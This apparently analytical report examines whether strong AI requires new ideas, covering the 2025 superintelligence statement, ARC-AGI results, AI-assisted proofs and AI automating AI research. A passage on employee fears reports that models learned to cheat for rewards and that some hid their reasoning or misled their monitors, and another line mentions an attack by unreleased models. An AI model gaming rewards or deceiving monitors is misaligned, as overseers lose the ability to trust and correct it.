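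Many prominent people had by then opposed building the most capable systems. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on extreme risks, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks, a higher bar than strong AI. The prohibition would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that development would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". Almost 65,000 people signed that month, including Russell and the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

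The signatories disagree about whether the statement calls for a ban. Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an unequivocal call for a global ban. The difference may be small in practice, since nobody knows how to demonstrate that a superintelligence would be safe.

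The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% did not want a race to superintelligence. Hardin reports that 5% of respondents supported the present lack of regulation. The other 95% do not necessarily all oppose a race, because some may be undecided or want only modest rules.

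### Benefits forgone and competitors

Supporters of AGI expect it to help with disease, hunger and climate change, and if it is long delayed, people whom an earlier cure would have saved will die. The statement's supporters reply that specialised tools can bring most of these benefits with much less risk, though nobody knows how much of the benefit would be lost. AlphaFold supports their view, but general models also do remarkable work in narrow fields. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased general model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

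AI companies most often reply that if a careful developer stops, a less careful one may get there first. Anthropic's founders have argued this since they left OpenAI, and Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* (2023) describes their belief that leading on safety requires building advanced models. Rivals do step in, as happened when Anthropic refused certain military uses in 2026. The US Defense Department cut its use of the company's models, and Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks.

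But the argument works only if the careful company displaces a careless one. Suppose its project has a 6% chance of causing a catastrophe and its rival's has a 10% chance. If the rival gives up, the danger falls from 10% to 6%. If both carry on, and the two risks are independent, the danger rises to about 15%, and it could rise further if each neglects safety to stay ahead. Competition is a reason to doubt that one company can achieve much by stopping alone, so it supports rules that bind everybody, but it doesn't make strong AI a good goal.

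### "Unlikely" and "undesirable" are separate judgements

Whether strong AI will come soon and whether anyone should want it are different questions, and people have held all four combinations of answers.

| | Worth aiming for | The wrong aim, or too dangerous for now |
|---|---|---|
| **Probably coming fairly soon** | I. J. Good in 1965 | Bengio in 2025 |
| **Not soon, or nobody can say when** | McCarthy | Jordan in 2018 |

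Good and McCarthy both wanted strong AI, though Good expected it within decades and McCarthy refused to guess. Whether strong AI is likely and whether it is desirable are separate questions, because a good or bad outcome can be either likely or unlikely.

A forecast of when strong AI will arrive can still change how much a reason against pursuing it matters. Jordan's reason is partly about wasted effort, so it would be much weaker if strong AI were five years away and could help build the systems he wanted. Weizenbaum's reason doesn't depend on the date. The safety reason becomes more urgent as the date gets closer, which is why belief in a distant date did so much to keep people from studying safety.

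Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts seemed to discuss human-level AI even as a medium-term possibility, partly because the founders' forecasts had failed. Its dangers therefore seemed remote too. Hayes and Ford suggested in a footnote that people who worried about superintelligence were imagining a machine with superhuman political ambition. In 2015 Andrew Ng, a leading deep learning researcher, compared worrying about evil robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Official advice to governments in 2016 and 2017 expressed similarly little concern.

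The breakthroughs argument provides another excuse for delaying safety research. If strong AI depends on ideas nobody has had, nobody knows what it will look like, and the research may be wasted on the wrong design. This was a serious point, since someone who had spent the 1980s making expert systems safe would have learned little that applies to a language model. But a few problems, such as how to give a machine a goal it won't pursue in some disastrous way, arise in almost any design, and researchers could have started on those much earlier.

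Dismissing the danger also required being very sure that strong AI was far off. In the earlier example of waiting times, someone certain that five successive discoveries remained gave strong AI a 1.2% chance of arriving within 20 years, while someone who thought one and five equally likely gave it 37%. If both believe that strong AI would have a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, the first puts the danger over those 20 years at about 0.1% and the second at 3.7%. Many people would ignore a 0.1% risk, but hardly anyone would board an aeroplane that had a 3.7% chance of crashing.

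Some of the best-known converts changed their forecasts first. Hinton said in 2023 that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. Bengio, supporting the 2025 statement, said AI could surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks "within just a few years".

By late 2026 this combination of views had spread to people who build the systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, and reported that many employees no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Training by trial and error had made the models better at cheating for rewards, and some hid their reasoning or wrote misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. One researcher said that if models became smarter than their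 makers, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully".

The sources were anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many employees agree with them. A company may also benefit from a reputation for building models too powerful to sell. But these employees would lose money if their employers stopped, and neither company dismissed the concern in its reply. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage.

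Some of the employees think the problem is fixable, some would keep the strongest models inside the companies, and others would stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson said of the second option that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI had not released.

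## Whether the abilities said to be missing needed new ideas

The models that some employees fear at their own companies can already do much of what sceptics, less than ten years earlier, said deep learning could not do. Whether this counts against the breakthroughs argument depends on how developers achieved it. If they only enlarged and adjusted known methods, the sceptics were wrong that ideas were missing, but if they needed new ideas, the sceptics were wrong only about how long those ideas would take.

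### What sceptics said deep learning lacked

In about 2019, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, gathered the published arguments in *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*. The collection treats a technique as a current method if people already knew it and it involved no "qualitatively new ideas".

The psychologist Gary Marcus, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and the cognitive scientist Brenden Lake and his colleagues all thought machines needed causal models, which represent what would happen if somebody changed something. A network trained on weather records can learn that rain tends to follow a falling barometer, but the records alone don't show whether pushing the needle down by hand would make it rain. Pearl argued that no number of such records can answer questions about interventions without added assumptions about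 causes.

Critics also listed compositionality, the ability to understand new combinations of familiar parts, among the missing abilities. A person who learns the made-up verb "dax" immediately understands "dax twice". In 2017 Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks on simple commands, including "jump" by itself and many combinations of other verbs. The networks nearly always failed on new combinations such as "jump twice".

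Marcus's other complaints were that deep learning needed far too much data and carried little over from one task to the next.

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell wrote that machines still needed language, common sense, and the ability to build new concepts on top of old ones, as physicists do. He thought they also needed to discover abstract actions to plan with, just as a traveller plans to fly to Rome without planning each muscle movement. They would also have to manage their own thinking by choosing which lines of thought were worth pursuing.

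Yann LeCun, who rejects language models as a route to strong AI, thinks the missing part is a world model, which predicts how the world will change after an action. In 2022 he proposed networks that predict an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel or word, because most details, like the movement of leaves in the wind, are unpredictable and irrelevant. He has since left Meta to found a company that builds such systems.

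LeCun also had a mathematical argument against language models. If each token has a chance e of being a fatal mistake, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 1% and 500 tokens, that is about 0.7%. The formula is right if mistakes are independent and cannot be corrected. The argument has failed in practice because models now write tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning, and they find and correct errors in earlier steps.

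François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, made the most influential case. In 2019 he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already knows and how much experience it gets. A program that plays superb chess after millions of games is very skilled but may have little intelligence in this sense. In 2024 he complained that OpenAI had "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, presents this remark as a criticism of the industry's overindulgence in language models.

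### Mitchell's four fallacies

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute (not the Mitchell who wrote about autonomous agents) argued in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that people keep expecting strong AI too early because of four mistaken assumptions.

**Narrow intelligence is on a continuum with general intelligence.** Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy, and Mitchell's examples include descriptions of Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. GPT-3 now looks like a poor example, since later general-purpose models descend from it fairly directly. But people still make the mistake when they treat a higher score on one test as progress towards general intelligence. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did vastly better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar games. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the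 AGI era*, both models scored 61 on a broad index of abilities from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and Astra did worse than Sol on customer support and on reasoning over long documents.

Moravec noticed that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for machines, while tasks people find hard tend to be easier for them. People expect a machine that can do advanced mathematics to have no trouble crossing a crowded pavement because they judge difficulty by their own effort. Moravec's explanation was that perception and movement evolved over a very long time and work so well that we don't notice them, while deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed. Mitchell quotes a DeepMind paper that called Go one of "the most challenging of domains", and Marcus's reply that charades is much harder for AI.

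The case for calling this a fallacy has held up best. In July 2026, Alberto marvelled in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that a model that could work on research mathematics scored 7.8% on games that most people can play after a few minutes.

In 1976, Drew McDermott used the term "wishful mnemonics" to criticize programmers who name a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then suppose that it understands. He suggested calling it "G0034" and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. Mitchell extends the complaint to words like "learning" and to the names of tests. For instance, machines had beaten people on the General Language Understanding Evaluation without having a general understanding of language, because they could exploit statistical shortcuts in its questions. The same warning applies to ARC-AGI, since people may infer from its name that a system with a perfect score is AGI.

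Mitchell disputes the assumption, held by most AI researchers, that intelligence is all in the brain and needs no body. Some researchers have even estimated how much computing power would match a brain. Mitchell cites psychologists who think that abstract concepts develop from bodily experience, and evidence that the brain's systems for thought are closely linked to those for sensing and moving. She concludes that human intelligence is an integrated whole, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a purely rational superintelligence without emotions or common sense.

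Her evidence is about how people think, and it doesn't show that every intelligent system must work the same way. By 2026 systems without bodies could write software and prove theorems, so a body is evidently unnecessary for much of what people call intelligence, though it may be necessary for some of the rest.

Mitchell's fallacies are better reasons to doubt confident forecasts than to expect a long wait for strong AI. Someone who commits all four may still be right by luck. The second fallacy can also mislead sceptics, because a task that looks impossibly hard to a person may be easy for a machine.

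### How the ARC-AGI scores rose

Chollet built his first test, ARC-AGI-1, around skills that nobody could have practised. Each task shows about three to five pairs of small coloured grids. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rule might be to extract a pattern from its background or to reflect shapes in a red line. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format but often requires several rules in succession.

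ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of games without instructions. A player has to find out by trying things what the controls do and what counts as winning. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the score for each level at launch was

(human actions ÷ machine's actions)²

with a maximum of 1, where the human figure came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A machine that needs ten times as many actions as that player therefore scores 1% on the level. A total of 62.7% could mean that a machine finished every level with about 26% more actions than the person, or that it played most levels perfectly and failed the others.

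| Test | Early result | Result by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5%, GPT-4o, 2024 | 98.5%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 95.8%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1%, every model tested, March 2026 | 79%, Claude Fable 5.2; 70.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 38.3%, GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra |

Ordinary people average 60% on ARC-AGI-2, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. The latest figures for the first two tests come from *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 81.2% instead of 79% for Fable 5.2 on the standard setup of the third test.

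A model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses software to condense its history when it gets too long.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) discusses one way high scores can mislead, a kind of overfitting that depends on knowledge, in which a model does well on a hidden test because its training covered so much similar material. This may explain part of the rise in scores on the first two tests, whose format had been public for years. It is a weaker explanation for ARC-AGI-3, where each game has its own rules, though developers had six months to practise on the public games.

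### Where each ability stands at the end of 2026

In May 2026 the best models still could not form a working causal model of an unfamiliar game. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize's staff studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus had identified by its fourth step that one control rotates a container, and by its sixth that another pours paint. It never combined these findings to infer that it should line up the container before dipping it. The models also mistook new games for familiar ones, such as Tetris or Breakout, and played by the wrong rules.

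Four months later GPT-6 Astra wrote down the mechanics of each game as compact rules, in a shorthand it made up as it went, and used them to plan. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, on the adapted setup, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The median is an easier standard than the second-best of ten people, but ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead on this measure. ARC Prize concluded that Astra could efficiently build causal models of new environments, at least in closed games whose rules never vary.

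Pearl's mathematical point still holds, since it concerned what a system can learn from passive records, but the sceptics wrongly assumed that deep learning systems would stay passive. A game-playing system intervenes when it presses buttons, and a model trained on human writing learns from many statements about causes by people who had already worked them out.

Compositionality looked like a fundamental obstacle until recently. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) reviewed 82 approaches as of February 2026. They found that scores typically fell by a factor of two or three between the first ARC test and the second, whatever the approach, and inferred "fundamental limitations in compositional generalization". By November, GPT-6.2 Astra's scores on the two tests were less than three points apart. A weakness shared by all current systems is evidence that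 something is hard, but it doesn't show that the limit is permanent.

These abilities came more from training than from new network designs. In 2023 Lake and Baroni themselves trained a standard transformer on a long series of small invented languages, and it learned to combine made-up words much as people do. Vahdati and colleagues attribute the gains on the ARC tests to methods that use more computation while solving a problem, by proposing an answer, checking it against the examples and revising it.

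Common sense was easier to achieve. A modern language model can correctly interpret Bar-Hillel's example of the box in the playpen, although nobody programmed in the size of a toy box. Models acquired most of this knowledge by predicting enormous amounts of text, and no later idea seems to have been essential. This is the clearest case of scaling supplying something that sceptics thought needed a discovery.

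The remaining problem is reliability. Live Science reports that Artificial Analysis measured how often Astra hallucinates, or states falsehoods as facts, and found a rate of 51% at the highest effort setting, down from 92% for Sol. OpenAI's own tests gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol. The rates differ so much presumably because the tests used very different questions, but in both cases Astra improved greatly on Sol and still made errors.

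LeCun's case is harder to judge. The rules that Astra wrote down for each game amount to a small world model. But the games take place on coloured grids, which are far simpler than a kitchen or a street, and none of them involves a body, so they can't test his claim that predicting words is a poor way to learn how the physical world behaves.

Data efficiency depends on which data one counts. Within a game, Astra learns from fewer actions than most people need. But developers train large models on more than ten trillion words or parts of words, roughly 100,000 times the hundred million or so that a teenager has heard or read. Chollet's definition of intelligence accounts for both prior knowledge and experience, but researchers have not agreed on how to weigh the two. If training counts as experience, the most capable machines still learn far less efficiently than people.

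Russell's list is also mixed. Agents now plan in abstract steps, and reasoning models try an approach, drop it and try another, which is at least a crude way of managing their own thinking. These systems are weakest at continual learning, the ability to build on what they learn, which Hassabis puts first.

Chollet has changed his forecast. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, he still said that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had "plateaued on true generalization". Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that in spring 2026 he said any rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3 would be real progress towards AGI. After Astra's result in September, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had expected and brought his date for AGI forward, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra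 baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

Marcus took the same result as support for his views. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that Astra builds them. He has a point, since the shorthand is symbolic. But in 2018 he had argued for hybrid systems that combine deep learning with machinery for handling symbols. If Astra learned to write symbols through training, with no such machinery built in, then he correctly predicted what a capable system would do but was wrong about how to make one. As Marcus complains, OpenAI has said too little about how Astra works for outsiders to tell whether this is what happened.

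### What counts as a new idea

Whether the sceptics were right about breakthroughs depends on whether the transformer, reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and agent software count as new ideas.

The scaling formula from earlier in this report suggests a way to tell an engineering improvement from a conceptual breakthrough. An engineering improvement has much the same effect as buying more computation, so a developer without it could catch up by spending more. A breakthrough can reach a lower loss than the older method would at any level of spending, because the older method levels off at a higher loss.

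Most earlier language networks read text in order and kept everything they had read in a fixed-size memory. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier token. The network scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes a weighted average of the information those tokens carry. Researchers were already using this method, called attention, for translation by 2014, as an addition to the older networks. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017) showed that a network could work without the older networks' step-by-step reading.

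Kaplan and colleagues compared the two designs in 2020. The older one predicted about as well as the transformer near the beginning of a passage, but it stopped improving after roughly the first hundred tokens, while the transformer kept improving. By the test above, the transformer was more than engineering. This conclusion is tentative because newer networks with a fixed-size memory have come much closer to the transformer's performance. srconstantin, who counted network designs among the minor advances, would presumably consider the transformer a minor advance too.

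In reinforcement learning on written reasoning, a developer gives a model problems with checkable answers, and the model makes many attempts at each, writing out its reasoning. The training program then adjusts the model's connections to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely. Every part of this method is old. Researchers had formulas for such adjustments by the early 1990s, and knew by 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps.

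The effect was still large. ARC-AGI-1 scores took four years to go from 0% to 5%. Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2024), Chollet said o3 showed an ability to adapt "never seen before in the GPT-family models". Simply making models bigger had not produced this ability. The Decoder reports that Chollet pointed to GPT-4.5, a very large model without this training, which was still far behind people on ARC tasks. In ARC Prize's review of 2025, Mike Knoop, who founded ARC Prize with Chollet, ranked reasoning systems alongside the invention of language models but still thought that AGI needed new ideas.

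There is good evidence on the other side. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues compared models before and after such training, allowing up to several hundred attempts at each problem. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models solved as many problems or more when given enough attempts. The training seemed mostly to make models more reliable at finding solutions they could already find occasionally. That would make the training engineering rather than a new idea, though the models were fairly small and the problems were mostly mathematics and code. Also, a model that succeeds once in 300 attempts is of little use when nobody can pick out the right answer.

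**Agent software**, the ordinary program around a model that stores its notes, runs its commands and condenses its history, can make a great difference to results. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two settings raised Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. One kept the model's reasoning from move to move, and the other summarised old material instead of cutting it off. The standard setup had discarded the reasoning after each action, and much of the low score was due to that loss.

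These repairs are useful but hardly discoveries. A better model can also do without them, since GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, well above Sol's score with both. Software designed for particular games doesn't carry over to others. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 used a hand-built setup and scored 97.1% on a game the setup's designers knew and 0% on one they didn't. Tufa Labs, whose entry won a prize in the 2026 competition, found that hand-crafted tools made its system worse. ARC Prize reports that the team credited its gains to better underlying models and to using images as well as text. These results fit Sutton's argument that general methods eventually outperform hand-built ones.

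### How the count changes the verdict

Whether a method counts as a new idea depends on the date of the lists. The transformer appeared in 2017, and AI Impacts named reinforcement learning among the current methods in 2019. By AI Impacts' definition, then, the only serious candidate for a later breakthrough is the combination of reinforcement learning with written reasoning.

| What counts as a breakthrough | Breakthroughs from 2017 to 2026 | Verdict on the sceptics |
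|---|---|---|
| Only an idea on the scale of backpropagation | None | Wrong: known ideas supplied most of the abilities on the lists |
| A new method that does what more computation could not | One or two | Right that ideas were missing, wrong if they expected a long wait |
| Any useful change of design | Hundreds | Right, but such ideas arrive constantly and give no reason to expect a delay |

The sceptics' forecasts do badly in every row. Rodney Brooks, for example, wrote in 2018 that human-level AI would take hundreds of years, and named common sense as one of the hard problems. But the rows have different implications for abilities that are still missing, such as continual learning. On the strict count, "this needs a breakthrough" has been a poor prediction, which is a reason to discount it for these abilities too. On the middle count, it has been a fairly good prediction, and the important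 question is how fast breakthroughs come.

Two breakthroughs in the nine years from 2017 to 2026 would mean an average wait of about four and a half years. In the simple model of waiting times, the chance of two more within the next ten years would then be about 65%, compared with 5% if the average wait were 29 years. But starting the count in the year of a breakthrough exaggerates the rate. If the count starts in 2012, when the deep learning boom began, the average wait is seven years and the chance is 42%. Even so, a sceptic who accepts the middle count has to explain why the next ideas will come more slowly than the last ones did.

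### Results that would separate the two readings

The most direct evidence would come from removing one ingredient at a time. Suppose researchers trained a model with a hundred times the computation but no reinforcement learning on written reasoning, and gave it the same agent software as its rivals. If it matched them on games like those in ARC-AGI-3, reinforcement learning would have been a way to save money. If it levelled off far below them, as GPT-4.5 seemed to, the sceptics would have been right that something was missing. Hardly anyone outside the largest companies can afford the experiment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model to years of research on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't show what each contributed or whether any of it involved a new idea.

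An easier method is to list the missing abilities in advance. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, on ten tasks they chose at the end of 2024, and in September 2026 Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of them. Visual perception would be another good test. If models' mistakes about pictures become steadily rarer as developers add images and computing power, perception was an engineering problem. If mistakes stay about as common through two or three tenfold increases in computation, then fall when somebody changes how models learn to see, perception needed a new idea.

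Training a model on only as much language as a child encounters would be a harder test, because developers could not pass it by adding data. If a model trained on a hundred million words reasoned as well as a teenager, its developers would almost certainly have discovered something new, and scaling as it is now practised would not count as a substitute.

ARC Prize plans to test a different ability in ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to release in early 2027. According to Faisal, the test will focus on what the foundation calls the invention gap, using tasks that require coming up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

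## Whether AI can make the missing discoveries itself

A machine that could invent new ideas would undermine sceptics' rarely stated assumption that people will make the missing discoveries at a human pace. I. J. Good had rejected that assumption by 1965, because designing machines is intellectual work that a good enough machine could do. Researchers now call this recursive self-improvement. According to Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that before 2029 AI will be able to build its own successor without human help.

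AI could weaken the breakthroughs argument by shortening the wait for each discovery, even if it didn't make the discoveries alone. In the earlier model of waiting times, five successive discoveries averaging 15 years each had a 1.2% chance of all arriving within 20 years. Halving every wait raises that to about 13%.

Sceptics reply that current systems are good at carrying out and combining known ideas but cannot reliably make conceptual leaps. If so, people must first discover what would let a machine make them, and until then AI speeds up only the work between leaps. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) concedes that this is possible but considers it unlikely. It says that more computing power and data might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that this might need a new idea, such as a replacement for the transformer.

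### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was a good test of the sceptics' claim, because mathematicians had said in advance that it needed new ideas. It concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are spread out. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that all the zeros that matter lie on one line. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people were "pretty sure a new type of mathematics has to be created" to prove it, or a new connection found between separate areas of mathematics. Tao later guessed that a proof with AI's help might come in 2050.

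An early attempt to prove the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, Anthropic's model, seemed to support caution about whether AI can make the missing discoveries itself. Scientific American reports that Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and used 60 agents to vet its approaches. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros lie on the critical line, a higher share than anyone had proved before. Anthropic presented this result as an extension of mathematicians' existing ideas. James Maynard of Oxford saw no way to get from any of these approaches to a proof of the full hypothesis.

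The full proof came about three months later, on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on it with Claude for roughly six weeks. He guided the approach, but said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who compared the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Strogatz thought Alpöge had played a central part in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

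So a person supplied at least some of the direction, and the model did most of the work. It is harder to tell whether the proof contains a new concept. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the October proof combined many things people had toyed with but never put together. At first glance, he thought the November proof used "completely different ingredients". Maynard thought it was too early to say how much of the November proof was new theory rather than existing technique.

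The original proof is 17 million lines of computer code, which nobody can read through. A rewrite of about 76,000 lines has since passed independent checks, and readable explanations are beginning to appear, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). So mathematicians should be able to answer the question fairly soon.

On the same day, news came of an unfinished proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome who had worked on it for almost 12 years without AI. His former thesis adviser, Brian Conrad, called it credible and without major gaps. If the proof holds up, a person could prove the hypothesis without AI, and AI mainly made the work faster.

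Even if the November proof turns out to be a recombination of known methods, that would do little to support a sceptic's case. The transformer and reasoning models also recombined methods that researchers already had. If those count as breakthroughs, similar recombinations made by machines should too.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of work by one agent running day and night.

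People disagree about where the method came from. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took it up after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work with Alpöge, and OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents carried out a key idea that came from people, whereas OpenAI's account leaves open that the agents found it themselves. Either way, Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, were already working on a rival proof, and in November they released a stronger result that needs no outside force.

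The human and AI contributions are easier to separate in a result from theoretical physics. VentureBeat reports that the physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points in space and time. GPT-6 Astra then led the detailed proof work. Craig called the result much more an answer in principle than in practice.

Some mathematicians object that such results explain very little. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes Tao as saying "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" and comparing the AI companies' approach to strip-mining. The objection is serious in mathematics, where understanding is much of the goal, but it matters less for strong AI, because a new training method would work whether or not anybody understood why.

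### How much AI research AI now does

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its systems, up from a few per cent before February 2025. But code is a poor measure of discovery, since most of it implements ideas that somebody has already had. One employee said that people usually have the ideas, and models implement and test them about ten times faster than before.

The share of research that Claude leads from start to finish, under supervision, is a better measure. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. Sarma and colleagues suggest that anyone who assumes a long timeline should reconsider if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

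METR, a non-profit that studies the abilities and risks of AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports METR's best guess that about 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in research.

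Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The philosopher Toby Ord points out that one of the models came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that, he estimates from the public scores that progress was only 1.4 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's cautions that the scores cover tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow.

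Even a true doubling would not show that AI makes conceptual discoveries. Staff told METR that they use AI mainly as an assistant. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's summary of METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

The best evidence that AI can do research more independently comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026. The problem was how a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between how well the weak supervisor did alone and how well the strong model did when trained on correct answers. Two people working for about a week closed 23% of the gap. A group of Claude agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. People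 chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Anthropic also tested research judgement, using 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Each model received the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, given the session's outcome, compared this proposal with the researcher's choice. The best model in November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and the best in April 2026 won 64%. These win rates overstate the models' judgement because the test used only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so the improvement is more informative than either rate.

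Anthropic's main reply to sceptics is that few advances depend on conceptual breakthroughs. Ideas like the transformer arrive years apart, and most progress comes from enlarging something, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that kind of work can produce the abilities AI still lacks, AI is probably already shortening the wait for them. But doubling the pace of routine research may shorten the wait very little if those abilities require another idea like the transformer.

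### Diminishing returns

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. In a second article, he argues that running more agents in parallel will not make up the difference. Extra agents solve many problems faster, but they help much less with harder problems, and Naam thinks they seem weak at conceptual breakthroughs.

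One of his figures comes from OpenAI, where token use per researcher grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. If output grows as a power of input, this implies an exponent of about 0.1, because 124^0.1 ≈ 1.6. At that exponent, doubling the output takes about 1,000 times the input. The calculation is crude, since researchers use tokens for much besides running experiments, and the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

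Forecasts of an intelligence explosion depend heavily on this kind of return. Suppose each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Then

next wait = last wait × d / g

- **g** is the factor by which research output rises when the number of AI researchers doubles.
- **d** is the factor by which each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before.

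The waits get shorter only if g is larger than d. For illustration, the table assumes that d is 1.5 and that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Effect of doubling the AI researchers | g | Successive waits, in months |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption of Alan Chan and colleagues | 2.6 | 12, 6.9, 4.0, 2.3 |
| Assumption of Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson | 2 | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| Exponent of 0.1, as in the OpenAI figures | 1.07 | 12, 16.8, 23.5, 32.9 |

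In the second row, the waits would never total more than 48 months, however many doublings followed. Genewein and colleagues call this hyperbolic growth, which in theory becomes infinite in finite time. They expect real obstacles to slow it long before then, but nobody knows when.

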